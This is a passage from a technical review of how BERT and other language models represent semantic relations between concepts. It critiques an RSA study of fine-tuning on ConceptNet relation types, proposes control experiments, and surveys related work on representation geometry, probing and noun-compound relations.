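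Becker and colleagues' classifier gives a rough idea of how well relations can be predicted from word meanings alone. They gave a small network the word2vec vectors of two concepts. Word2vec is an older system without attention that gives each word one vector regardless of context. After training on about 29,000 labelled pairs, which also adjusted the word vectors, the network had an average F1 of 0.71 across 14 relation labels. Gawin's probe had an average F1 of 0.79 on three broad types. The scores are not directly comparable, because Becker and colleagues used different labels and many more training pairs, and tested on the pairs in which ConceptNet had most confidence. Still, given these results, it is unclear whether BERT's [CLS] vector adds anything to what a classifier could learn from the two words separately. A probe trained on word2vec vectors for Gawin's 3,600 pairs would provide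 the missing baseline.

Becker and colleagues also added unrelated pairs to their data so that the classifier could not rely on word class alone. They made half of these by replacing one concept with another from the same relation, and the other half by reversing real pairs. The classifier had an F1 of only 0.59 for this new category, so it often failed to tell real pairs from false ones. Gawin's classifier never had to reject a false pair, so it could label (wheel, flower) part-whole merely because wheels are often parts and flowers often have parts.

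The three relation types are also less uniform than their names suggest. According to ConceptNet, *has-a* is often the reverse of *part-of*, so the part-whole group contains both *gearshift* → *car* and *bird* → *wing*. A model that sorted pairs by the direction of the relation would separate these two and score lower as a result. *Distinct-from* links two members of a set, such as red and blue, neither of which is a kind of the other. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) sorts the relations of several knowledge sources into 13 groups and places *distinct-from* with antonymy under "distinctness", not with the taxonomic relations.

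This mismatch cannot fully explain the low pretrained score. If BERT had formed a clean cluster for each of the nine labels, the score for the three broad types would still have been about 0.27, even if related labels were no closer together than unrelated ones. So the pretrained [CLS] vectors do not cluster strongly by individual label either. A separate RSA score for the nine labels could still show weaker clustering.

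Some of the labels are wrong. Raw ConceptNet entries include "Hongkong" *is-a* "in china" and "repetition" *is-a* "a way of". Correct labels can also be missing. When Becker and colleagues showed annotators 200 pairs with a randomly chosen extra relation, the extra relation applied in 9% of cases. These errors probably lowered the scores of both models. They also make Gawin and colleagues' results for gpt-4o-mini harder to interpret, because some of its answers may have been reasonable but absent from ConceptNet.

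### What the rise to 0.77 shows

The fine-tuned model's score measures how well its vectors match the labels it was trained to predict. Networks trained as classifiers tend to produce similar vectors for members of the same class, whatever the classes are, which researchers call neural collapse. The score was therefore likely to rise sharply for any labels BERT could learn. The rise shows that BERT can arrange pairs by these labels, but it may be weak evidence about relations in particular.

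Gawin does not say whether he calculated the RSA scores on the training pairs, the test pairs or both. This matters because if he used all 3,600, then 91% of the distances involve at least one pair that BERT had trained on. A rough calculation suggests that he may have used all of them. If every pair lay squarely inside the cluster for the type that the model predicts, the test pairs alone would score about 0.59 at 90% accuracy. If the model also classified all its training pairs correctly, the full dataset would score about 0.74, which is closer to the reported 0.77. The calculation is not conclusive, because the test pairs alone could also reach 0.77 if the misclassified ones lay near the borders between clusters.

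The shuffled-label control does not help with this question, because Gawin did not fine-tune a model on arbitrary labels and then calculate its RSA score. BERT might well memorise shuffled labels for 2,520 training pairs. It would then cluster those pairs by meaningless labels, and could score high on them but near zero on new pairs. Only the score on new pairs would distinguish memorised labels from learned ones.

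A more informative version would use labels that BERT can learn but that mix the relation types. One group could contain *is-a*, *part-of* and *used-for*, a second *defined-as*, *has-a* and *causes*, and a third *distinct-from*, *made-of* and *capable-of*, so that each group has one label of every type. If BERT fine-tuned on these groups also scored about 0.77 against them, the original result would show only that fine-tuning makes BERT cluster by whatever it has to predict. If the mixed groups were much harder to learn, the three relation types would correspond either to something BERT already had from pretraining or to cues, such as word class, that labels of the same type share. The pretraining explanation would count against Gawin's claim that the schemata are not emergent.

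The researcher could test for abstraction by leaving out one label of each type during fine-tuning. For example, BERT might be trained on *part-of* and *has-a*, then tested on *made-of* pairs. If these clustered with the other part-whole pairs, and the same happened for the other two types, the model would have learned something more general than the individual labels. Gawin's test pairs cannot show this because all their labels appeared in training.

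### Controls that would settle the question

The controls fall into two groups, because Gawin makes one claim about pretraining and another about fine-tuning.

| Control | Claim it tests | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Score every layer of pretrained BERT, using the concepts' own vectors as well as [CLS] | Relational structure is absent after pretraining | A clearly higher score at another layer or position |
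| Standardise the pretrained vectors before scoring | Same | A large rise in the score |
| Score pretrained [CLS] vectors for word class | Low RSA means that a category is not represented | A score near zero for word class too |
| Score only test pairs that share no concept with the training pairs | Fine-tuning creates schemata that apply to new concepts | A large fall from 0.77 |
| Replace the second concept of each test pair with one from another pair with the same label | The fine-tuned model responds to the relation between two concepts | Little change in its predictions |
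| Use the same word classes and similar phrase lengths for every relation type | The clusters reflect relation type | The clusters merge |
| Fine-tune on groups that mix the relation types | The clusters are specific to relation type | An equally high score for the mixed groups |
| Leave out one label of each type during fine-tuning | The schemata are abstract | The new pairs scatter across the clusters |

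Most of these need no new data. The mixed groups only require assigning the nine labels differently, and the first three require no further training. The matched word classes would take the most work, because ConceptNet has few functional pairs such as (lamp, illumination), and a researcher would probably have to write many of them by hand.

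## What pretraining and fine-tuning each do to the geometry

The rise in BERT's RSA score from 0.04 to 0.77 is hard to interpret without knowing what structure its vectors already had after pretraining and how fine-tuning generally changes a model's vectors. Researchers have studied both, but mostly with grammatical categories, emotions and artificial tasks rather than relation types.

### Word vectors during pretraining

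Papadimitriou and Prince applied RSA to 339 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), 153 from Pythia-12B and 186 from OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they compared the distances between single-word vectors with human similarity ratings and with 0/1 hypotheses about grammar.

Both kinds of structure appeared early. In Pythia, the correlation with human ratings nearly reached its final level in the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The correlations with part of speech, dictionary tags and verb class peaked roughly 15% of the way through training, then settled at a lower level. The results for OLMo were similar, except that its correlation with part of speech kept rising.

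In the same study, Pythia's distances at the end of training correlated at 0.56 with human ratings for pairs chosen to test similarity, such as *car* and *truck*, but at only 0.21 for pairs chosen to test relatedness, such as *car* and *road*. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. Pretraining therefore put members of the same category close together, but did much less to bring together words linked in other ways. This is some evidence of taxonomic structure among single words, but the study did not test whether pairs with the same relation, such as (wheel, car) and (petal, flower), lie near each other.

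The grammatical scores were low, as Papadimitriou and Prince expected, because each hypothesis captures only one simple property. The ceiling probably contributes too, since it is low for a division into many small verb classes. Comparisons between checkpoints avoid this problem because the ceiling stays the same throughout training.

The vectors kept changing after these scores had levelled off. Words of similar frequency gradually moved closer together, and the pairs that converged most after step 20,000 were mainly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The vectors of less frequent words also kept traces of their random initial values. In a relation dataset full of rare words, the vectors would therefore vary partly for reasons unrelated to meaning, at least at the input layer.

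### Expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied the vector for the last token of a text, which reflects everything before it. They measured how many directions these vectors use with the effective rank,

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the *i*-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If almost all of it lies along one direction, the effective rank is close to 1.

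In the Pythia and OLMo-2 models, the effective rank fell sharply at the start of pretraining, then grew two- or threefold, and then fell again. During the expansion, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on factual questions came during the later compression. Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model with classes of unequal frequency and fewer vector dimensions than classes. The common classes separated first, and the rare ones formed their own clusters only during compression.

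They then followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through later training. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses and training on preferences between responses both raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for supervised fine-tuning, where normalised effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 over four stages. Those figures cover one unnamed model family, and most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the model and the training method.

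Effective rank does not use relation labels, so swapping the labels among a set of concept pairs would change the RSA score but not the rank. Compression would raise the RSA score for relation type only if the directions that gained variance distinguished relation types.

Directions with little variance can still matter for a model's performance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 0.838 to 0.225, no better than guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 0.849. The directions that contribute most to distances were therefore unnecessary for this task.

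### Why training on labels produces clusters

Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier adds a weight vector $w_k$ for each label *k*. The classifier multiplies it with the item's vector $h$ to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where *y* is the correct label. The direction in which $h$ would have to move to reduce this loss fastest is

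$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(w_y-w_k)$$

Fine-tuning pushes each pair's representation towards the weight vector for the correct label and away from the others, most strongly from wrong labels to which the model assigns high probability. Two part-whole pairs with the same predicted probabilities receive the same push, even if one concerns cars and the other flowers. The push weakens as the probability of the correct label, $p_y$, approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so training continues to separate the labels after the model has classified every item correctly.

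As the component for the label grows, topic has less effect on cosine distance, even though the push does not directly remove differences in topic. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also tends to remove components that the classifier does not use.

Liu and colleagues describe the end state, neural collapse, in which the spread within each class shrinks and the class averages approach a simplex, with all of them equally far apart. With three relation types, the averages form an equilateral triangle. After centring, the cosine distance is close to 0 within a type and close to 1.5 between types. The RSA score then approaches its ceiling of 0.82.

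This argument applies whatever the labels mean, but it covers only the items used in training. New items will cluster only as far as the model can predict their labels. Neural collapse also results from long training, whereas researchers usually fine-tune BERT for only a few passes through the data, so they should expect only part of the effect.

### Which layers change

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) used RSA without a hypothesis matrix to compare the distances among 5,000 tokens in each layer of BERT before and after fine-tuning. The three fine-tuning tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding answers in a passage, and parsing the grammatical links between words.

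Fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers. After training on sentence inference, the second-to-last layer still correlated at 0.84 with the original. The question-answering model stayed close to the original up to layer 7, but the parsing model diverged from it around layers 4 and 5. Freezing experiments were consistent with this, since performance on sentence inference suffered only when the frozen layers included the last two. In Gawin's fine-tuned model, the relation score climbs steeply from layer 5. This looks more like the parsing result, although a relation score and a before-and-after comparison measure different things.

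One probe in the study classified the semantic relation between two nouns in a sentence. Its F1 was 0.795 on pretrained BERT and 0.588 on BERT's input vectors, which contain no context. Pretraining therefore gave BERT information about relations that the probe could not get from the words alone, at least when a sentence expresses the relation. None of the three kinds of fine-tuning lowered this F1 by more than 0.026.

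Fine-tuning also changed the vectors for text from the training domain much more than those for Wikipedia sentences. In Gawin's experiment, BERT may therefore have learned to sort inputs in the format "CONCEPT1 [SEP] CONCEPT2" without reorganising the same concepts in other text. Scoring the fine-tuned model on ordinary sentences that contain both concepts would test this.

A layer can resemble its original quite closely even when one hypothesis score has changed greatly. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates, making the relation code five times as large raises the relation score from 0.012 to 0.28, but the squared distances before and after still correlate at 0.96. With a code ten times as large, the relation score is 0.76 and the correlation is about 0.65. A rise like Gawin's could therefore come from enlarging a weak signal without changing anything else in the vectors.

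### How much of the pattern is update size

Merchant and colleagues raised the possibility that layers near the output change more only because training gives them larger updates. Billa (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, including two that were not transformers. The main measure was Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after rotating one set of vectors to match another as closely as possible. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training, the change increased towards the output.

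Billa then rescaled the updates after every training step so that

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert} = 0.001$$

in every layer $\ell$, where $W_\ell$ stands for the layer's weights and $\Delta W_\ell$ for the update. This keeps the direction of each update but makes its relative size the same at every depth. If larger updates were the whole explanation, the increase towards the output should disappear.

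Update size seems to explain little of BERT's pattern. When update size was controlled, the slope of the increase was between 90% and 122% of its usual value across four training objectives. The comparison is not exact, because BERT went through the data once under this control and three times in standard training.

The result varied among the small GPT-style models. In GPT-2 and OPT, as in BERT, each layer's feed-forward network processes the output of attention. These three models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases. In Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the feed-forward network process the same input in parallel, and the slope was clearly positive in only 2 of 8 cases. The difference did not persist at larger sizes. An OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion both kept a positive slope when trained to predict the next token.

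None of Billa's training objectives used relation labels. The runs show where vectors change, and a large change near the output could raise or lower a relation score.

### What happens to the clusters

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, grouped items with the same label into as few clusters as possible without letting clusters overlap. If there is one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels. They measured the distance between two clusters as the width of the widest empty band that separates them.

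In the smallest BERT model, the parts of speech initially formed 3,936 clusters, and fine-tuning reduced these to 20. In the standard model, a linear classifier could separate the labels in four of the five tasks before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still pushed the labels further apart, as the cross-entropy argument predicts. In a task with 40 labels for the functions of prepositions, every label moved further from its nearest neighbour.

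Fine-tuning on one set of labels can also weaken the clusters for another. After Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging, which puts all prepositions in one class, all 40 preposition labels moved closer to their neighbours, and a probe's accuracy on them fell from 87.75% to 83.24%. Training on three broad relation types might similarly blur the difference between *part-of* and *made-of*. Scoring the nine ConceptNet labels within each type would show whether it does.

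Fine-tuning partly preserved the arrangement of the clusters. Even in the higher layers, the distances between labels correlated at more than 0.5 with the distances before fine-tuning. The nine labels provide 36 pairwise distances for this comparison. The same check would not be very informative for Gawin's three relation types, which have only three distances between them.

Zhou and Srikumar also calculated the distances between labels separately for training and test items, and correlated the two sets of distances. For a small BERT model, the correlation fell in every task where they could measure it.

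| Task | Train–test correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.96 | 0.72 | 94.25% | 94.43% |
| Grammatical relation | 0.93 | 0.78 | 92.93% | 94.48% |
| Preposition role | 0.84 | 0.54 | 74.22% | 74.57% |
| Preposition function | 0.82 | 0.44 | 86.26% | 85.08% |

Accuracy mostly improved, so it did not show that the two geometries had diverged. A single RSA score calculated on training and test pairs together would not show this either.

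### Models trained to compare relations

RelBERT is a fine-tuned model that produces one vector for a pair of words, with the aim of giving similar vectors to pairs in the same relation. It puts the two words into a prompt and averages the model's output vectors. Es-sebbani, Marquer and Bouraoui (2025), in *Modeling Complex Semantics Relations with Contrastively Fine-Tuned Relational Encoders*, developed several alternatives. The simplest uses a prompt such as "The relationship between [HEAD] and [TAIL] is [MASK]" and takes the vector at the blank. Its loss is

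$$-\sum_r\sum_{a,\,a^+}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(f(a),f(a^+))/\tau)}{\sum_{a^-}\exp(\cos(f(a),f(a^-))/\tau)}$$

where $f(a)$ is the vector for word pair *a*, $a^+$ is another pair in the same relation *r*, and $a^-$ is a pair that does not stand in that relation. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Minimising this loss brings pairs with the same relation together and pushes other pairs away, which is almost exactly what a 0/1 hypothesis matrix rewards. A high RSA score on the training relations would therefore be no surprise, and the more informative test is on relations the model was not trained on.

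The researchers tested the models with analogy questions, where the task is to pick from several word pairs the one with the same relation as a given pair. They trained some models on existing datasets, including the fact collections NELL and T-REX, and others only on about 80,000 examples that a Llama model had generated in 16 categories. These are the results for the larger models.

| Model | Training data | NELL | T-REX | Google analogies | Average of 8 tests |
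|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelBERT | Existing | 65.0% | 63.0% | 95.0% | 63.4% |
| Single prompt | Existing | 77.2% | 68.9% | 92.8% | 63.6% |
| Single prompt | Generated | 56.2% | 70.0% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Words encoded separately | Existing | 74.7% | 56.3% | 53.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained on generated examples did as well on T-REX as the one trained partly on T-REX data, though much worse on NELL. It also answered 92% of the Google questions. Many of these concern grammatical links, such as singular and plural, although none of the 16 categories was for such links. This suggests that the model learned something that extends beyond its training relations. The evidence is indirect, because some relations in the generated data may overlap with those in the tests. The comparison also lacks a score for a model without relation training, so some of the success may come from pretraining.

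The last row helps show whether a classifier can succeed from single words. This model computes a vector for each word separately and multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Its low average suggests that many relations are hard to identify unless the model processes both words together. But it did nearly as well as the single-prompt model on NELL, perhaps because the type of each entity is often enough to identify the relation. A dataset like NELL would therefore be a poor test of whether a model represents relations between concepts.

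### Fine-tuning without the scored labels

A model can be fine-tuned without the labels that a researcher later uses to score its representations. In that case, clusters that match those labels cannot arise merely because the loss rewarded them.

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. Keeman gave each model 80 texts that used emotion words and 96 that conveyed the same eight emotions only through a situation, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. Keeman used silhouette scores to measure whether the models' vectors for these texts grouped more by emotion or by type of text.

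| Model | Emotion, pretrained | Emotion, tuned | Text type, pretrained | Text type, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.108 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.117 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.133 |

In Llama-3-8B, instruction tuning made emotion the stronger grouping. A probe could identify the emotions about equally well in both versions, so Keeman concludes that instruction tuning reorganised information that was already there. In Gemma, grouping by emotion was weaker after instruction tuning, and the smallest model barely changed. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on this geometry across the three pairs.

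Even the Llama-3-8B result is tentative. All the silhouette scores are close to zero, and none of Keeman's 48 tests for grouping by emotion across different topics remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Keeman treats the geometry as exploratory and estimates that these tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed. The measurements also come from the layer where a probe worked best in each version. For texts with emotion words, this was layer 18 in the pretrained Llama-3-8B and layer 32, the last, in the tuned one, so some of the apparent reorganisation could be due to the difference in depth.

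*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports a clearer change. The task uses four nonsense words, each with a correct answer of "left" or "right". Occasionally a hidden context switches and all the correct answers reverse. A model that infers the switch should change its answer for *teq* after a single error on *baf*.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to predict the text of such sessions, without labelling the context. The models then inferred the switch in 76.1% of sessions, up from 16.2%. Their geometry also became more regular. The parallelism score, which measures whether the step from one context to the other has the same direction under different conditions, rose from 0.481 to 0.638. Accuracy rose from 0.591 to 0.666 for a classifier trained to tell the contexts apart under some conditions and tested under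 others. These changes were stronger in the middle and higher layers than in the lower ones.

The correct answer depends on the context and the word together, so clustering by answer would not have separated the contexts. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen a general structure useful for a task, as well as group items by their labels. The parallel steps resemble the constant offsets that Mikolov and colleagues proposed for word relations, although a hidden rule in a game is very different from a part-whole relation.

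Zeng and Wang also trained models for parallelism alone, without the prediction task, and the share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%. This supports the idea that the geometry helps models infer the switch. But this training used context labels to decide which steps should be parallel, so the models may have benefited partly from learning about the contexts. A control that used the same labels with a different geometric target would separate the two explanations.

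### What a rise in the score can show

A higher RSA score after fine-tuning means that the labels now account for more of the distances among the items tested. Fine-tuning could have raised the score by creating new distinctions, moving information into the measured vector, or strengthening a weak signal from pretraining.

Gawin's probe gives a rough idea of how much the last of these could contribute. Placing each test pair in a tight cluster for the type the fine-tuned model predicted gave an estimated RSA score of 0.59. The same calculation with the probe's predictions, which were 79% accurate and required no change to BERT, gives about 0.38 if the errors were spread evenly over the relation types.

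On this estimate, fine-tuning added much less information about new pairs than the rise from 0.04 to 0.77 suggests. Most of that rise would come from relation type becoming more prominent in the vectors. The probe was trained on relation labels and may have relied on cues from single words, so 0.38 does not measure abstract relational knowledge. It is still a fairer baseline than 0.04 for judging whether fine-tuning created relational structure.

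## Word pairs in models without relation training

Gawin's low RSA score for pretrained BERT was based only on the [CLS] vector. Other researchers have tested frozen models using the vectors of the words themselves, with word pairs chosen to separate shared relations from shared words. They found relational structure in several models, but it was usually weak and depended on the relation.

### Noun compounds that share a word or a relation

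A noun compound leaves the relation between its two words unstated. A kitchen chair is located in a kitchen, while a brick house is made of brick. Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2024), in *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?*, tested six models on 300 English compounds from a psychology experiment that distinguishes 16 relations. The compounds form 60 groups of five, each built around a target.

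| Compound | Word shared with the target | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| mountain breeze (target) | | located in |
| kitchen breeze | breeze | located in |
| storm breeze | breeze | during |
| mountain cabin | mountain | located in |
| mountain magazine | mountain | about |

The researchers compared every pair of compounds in a group except pairs such as *storm breeze* and *mountain magazine*, because the data do not record whether their relations match. This leaves nine comparisons per group, three between compounds with the same relation and six between compounds with different relations. In each set, a third of the comparisons share the first word, a third share the second and a third share neither. A model that responded only to shared words would therefore score zero.

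Each compound appeared in a short sentence such as "They are war riots". Ormerod and colleagues averaged the vectors for its words, calculated the Pearson correlation with a 0/1 hypothesis within each group, and averaged the results over the 60 groups. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored highest, at about 0.2. If shared words were the only other influence on the distances, this score would mean that sharing a relation brings two compounds closer by about a fifth as much as sharing a word does.

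BERT's scores were also positive when averaged over 25 copies trained from different random starting weights, so the result did not depend on a single training run. The scores were highest in the early and middle layers. These positive scores are some evidence that Gawin's result does not reflect a general lack of relational structure after pretraining, although compounds are a different kind of item from ConceptNet pairs. A Japanese version of BERT, included as a control, scored lower than the English models but often slightly above zero.

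The design controls for shared words but not for similar ones. Kitchens and mountains are both places, while a storm is an event, so *mountain breeze* could be closer to *kitchen breeze* than to *storm breeze* even if the model does not represent how the words in each compound are related. To test for this, the researchers also put the two words in separate sentences, such as "It is a war" and "They are riots", and averaged the vectors. Similarity between individual words affects both versions, but the model can combine the words only when they appear together.

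Processing the words together gave significantly higher scores than processing them separately in nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers, five of the six layers of DistilRoBERTa (a smaller version of RoBERTa), and most of BERT's layers. The difference was not significant for XLNet. XLNet's score for separate words was highest in the first layer, which suggests that it relied on associations between individual words and relations.

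### Where in the sentence the relation appears

GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the vector for *mountain* in *mountain stream* cannot reflect the word *stream*. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) used this property in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models* to find where the relation appears. They added a word after each compound, as in "It is a mountain stream and", and calculated an RSA score at each position and layer. The table shows the highest score at each position and the final-layer score for the added word.

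| Model | First word | Second word | Added word | Added word, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Phi-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

At the first word, the model has not yet processed the rest of the compound, so the score there measures how much similarity between individual words can account for. In all four models, the score roughly doubles by the word added after the compound. The added words (*and*, *but* and *that*) contain no information about the relation, so the model must have carried that information forward from the compound.

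Scores are highest in the middle layers of three of the models and in the second-to-last layer of Phi-1. In all four, scores drop sharply at the final layer, just before the model predicts the next word. Measuring only the final layer would miss most of the relational structure in these models.

When Kendrick and colleagues repeated the test with separate sentences, the scores were lower. The difference was significant in almost every layer of Llama and in the middle layers of GPT-2 and DeepSeek. In Phi-1 it was significant mainly in the later layers.

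### RSA and a probe on the same compounds

Ormerod and colleagues also applied RSA and a probe to the same 60 compounds. For each compound, 34 people had judged which of 18 relations were appropriate, so each compound has a list of 18 numbers. The lists for *gas lamp* and *propane stove* are similar because the first word of each compound names the fuel the object uses, while the list for *raindrops* is very different.

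The probe was a linear regression that predicted these 18 numbers from a compound's vector. The researchers trained it on 58 compounds and tested it on the remaining two. If $\tilde Y_i$ and $\tilde Y_j$ are the predictions and $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ the real lists, a test succeeds when

$$d(\tilde Y_i, Y_i) + d(\tilde Y_j, Y_j) < d(\tilde Y_i, Y_j) + d(\tilde Y_j, Y_i)$$

where $d$ is the mean squared error. In other words, the predictions have to fit better the right way round than swapped. Guessing would succeed half the time, and 60 compounds allow 1,770 tests.

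RSA and the probe gave largely the same results about which models represent relations. RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa did well on both measures, and the Japanese control model did poorly on both. The results differed for XLNet. The probe worked well on its vectors, but its RSA score for the full 18 ratings was often lower than the Japanese control's. The results also differed on whether BERT benefits from processing the words together. The benefit was significant with the probe in every layer but the first, while RSA with the full ratings showed no significant benefit in any layer.

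These disagreements fit the earlier point that a probe can pick out a few useful directions, whereas a distance adds up every direction. But the measures also disagreed the other way in XLNet and the multilingual model XLM, where the RSA score for the full ratings rose in the later layers while the probe's success rate fell. Ormerod and colleagues suggest that later layers may hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Alternatively, 58 examples may be too few to fit a regression on hundreds of coordinates, a problem that RSA avoids because it has no parameters to fit.

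A probe may succeed by using a cue other than the relation, and a positive RSA score may reflect something correlated with the relation. Comparing results from processing the two words together and separately strengthens both kinds of evidence, because it shows how much of each result depends on combining the words.

Kendrick and colleagues found that processing the words together clearly raised Llama's RSA score but made little difference to the probe. They conclude that Llama learned in pretraining which relations go with which words. The two results are compatible because the tests used different data. The RSA groups balance shared words against relations, but the probe's 60 compounds do not, so the probe could rely more heavily on familiar associations.

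Such associations can also cause errors in a probe's predictions. In the study by Ormerod and colleagues, the probe predicted high values of "made of" for *construction equipment*, though that relation applies to *steel equipment*, another compound in the set. Its predictions for *steel equipment* resembled the correct answer for *construction equipment*.

### Word leakage

Word leakage lets a probe succeed by memorising facts about words from its training pairs, such as that *plastic* often goes with *made-of*. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) measured how leakage affects probing for hypernymy in BERT. A hypernym is a more general term, as *building* is for *skyscraper*, and a hyponym is a more specific one.

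The researchers placed each word in a sentence from Wikipedia and trained a small neural network to judge whether one word was a hypernym of the other. Half the pairs were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each false pair used a wrong hypernym from the same broad class as the right one. In one version of the test, only the hyponyms were absent from training, and in the other, the hypernyms were absent too.

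| Vectors given to the probe | New hyponyms only | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| Best static word vectors, both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.4% | 47.5% |

The probe on BERT's vectors lost nearly all its advantage when the hypernyms were also new. A probe given only the hypernym did no better than guessing, so the advantage did not come simply from learning which words are usually hypernyms. The probe on BERT's vectors more likely learned what the vectors for members of each familiar category have in common. After enough examples involving *vehicle*, it could recognise a new kind of vehicle without having learned anything about hypernymy in general.

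BERT's predictions were also inconsistent between singular and plural sentences. Ravichander and colleagues had BERT complete sentences such as "A robin is a …" with one of nine categories. It was correct for 67.5% of 576 nouns in the singular, 44.1% in the plural ("Robins are …"), and only 36.6% in both.

Some of Gawin's 79% probe accuracy may come from this kind of leakage. The drop from 92.8% to 58.5% shows how large the effect can be, although a probe for three broad relation types may depend less on familiar words.

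### Six relations and a bilinear probe

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) covers six relations between nouns: hypernymy, hyponymy, the two directions of the part-whole relation, synonymy and antonymy. Unrelated pairs form a seventh class. To prevent leakage, the researchers kept all forms of a word together in either the training data or the test data.

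The nouns came from 352 published articles in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. The two nouns in a pair always came from different sentences. Pairing every occurrence of one noun with every occurrence of the other produced about 2.7 million examples, and a separate test of indirect hypernymy and hyponymy used another 6.9 million. There were far fewer distinct pairs of meanings: 3,571 for hypernymy, 1,637 for synonymy and 137 for antonymy.

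For words with vectors $e_w$ and $e_v$, the probe calculates a score for each relation $r$,

$$z_r = e_w^\top W_r\, e_v$$

and converts the scores into probabilities. The matrix $W_r$ contains a weight for every combination of a coordinate from the first vector with a coordinate from the second. The formula is called bilinear because it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. For a given first word, the score depends on how far the second word lies along the direction $W_r^\top e_w$. Each first word therefore has its own direction for each relation, unlike in the proposal of Mikolov and colleagues, where one offset serves every pair.

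A small example shows how the formula can capture direction. Suppose each word's vector is $(g, 1)$, where $g$ measures how general the word is, and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is then $g_v - g_w$. If *dog* has a generality of 1 and *animal* has 3, the score is 2 for (dog, animal) and −2 for (animal, dog). The matrix would also give a positive score to an unrelated pair such as (dog, vehicle), so a useful probe has to combine generality with other information.

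Cao and colleagues tested three kinds of model. ModernBERT fills in hidden words, Llama-3.1-8B predicts the next word, and LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which generates text by filling in many hidden words over several steps. The baseline was fastText, which, like word2vec, ignores context. The researchers corrected for how common each relation was by training the same probe on random vectors and subtracting its F1. In the table, the second word of a hypernymy pair is the more general one.

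| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonymy (second word is the whole) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronymy (second word is the part) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

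The three language models represent asymmetric relations, where the order of the words matters, more clearly than synonymy and antonymy. The amount of data cannot explain this, because there were only about 350 pairs of meanings for each direction of the part-whole relation, far fewer than for synonymy. Cao and colleagues suggest that language models benefit from jointly learning which words occur in similar contexts and which occur near each other. A simpler possibility is that the two words in an asymmetric pair usually differ in a consistent way, as in the generality example, while synonyms and antonyms do not.

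The probe, however, captured direction poorly. With Llama, it classified 25% of hypernymy pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 7% for the probe on random vectors. It also had trouble with transitivity, the rule that if a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a robin is an animal. After training only on direct links, it did fairly well on pairs two to six steps apart in the hierarchy, but at nine steps it was no better than the random-vector probe.

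The researchers also removed either the word or the useful information in its context. For hypernymy, removing the word lowered Llama's F1 by 0.17, and removing the contextual information lowered it by 0.06. ModernBERT's losses were 0.11 and 0.15, so it depended more on context.

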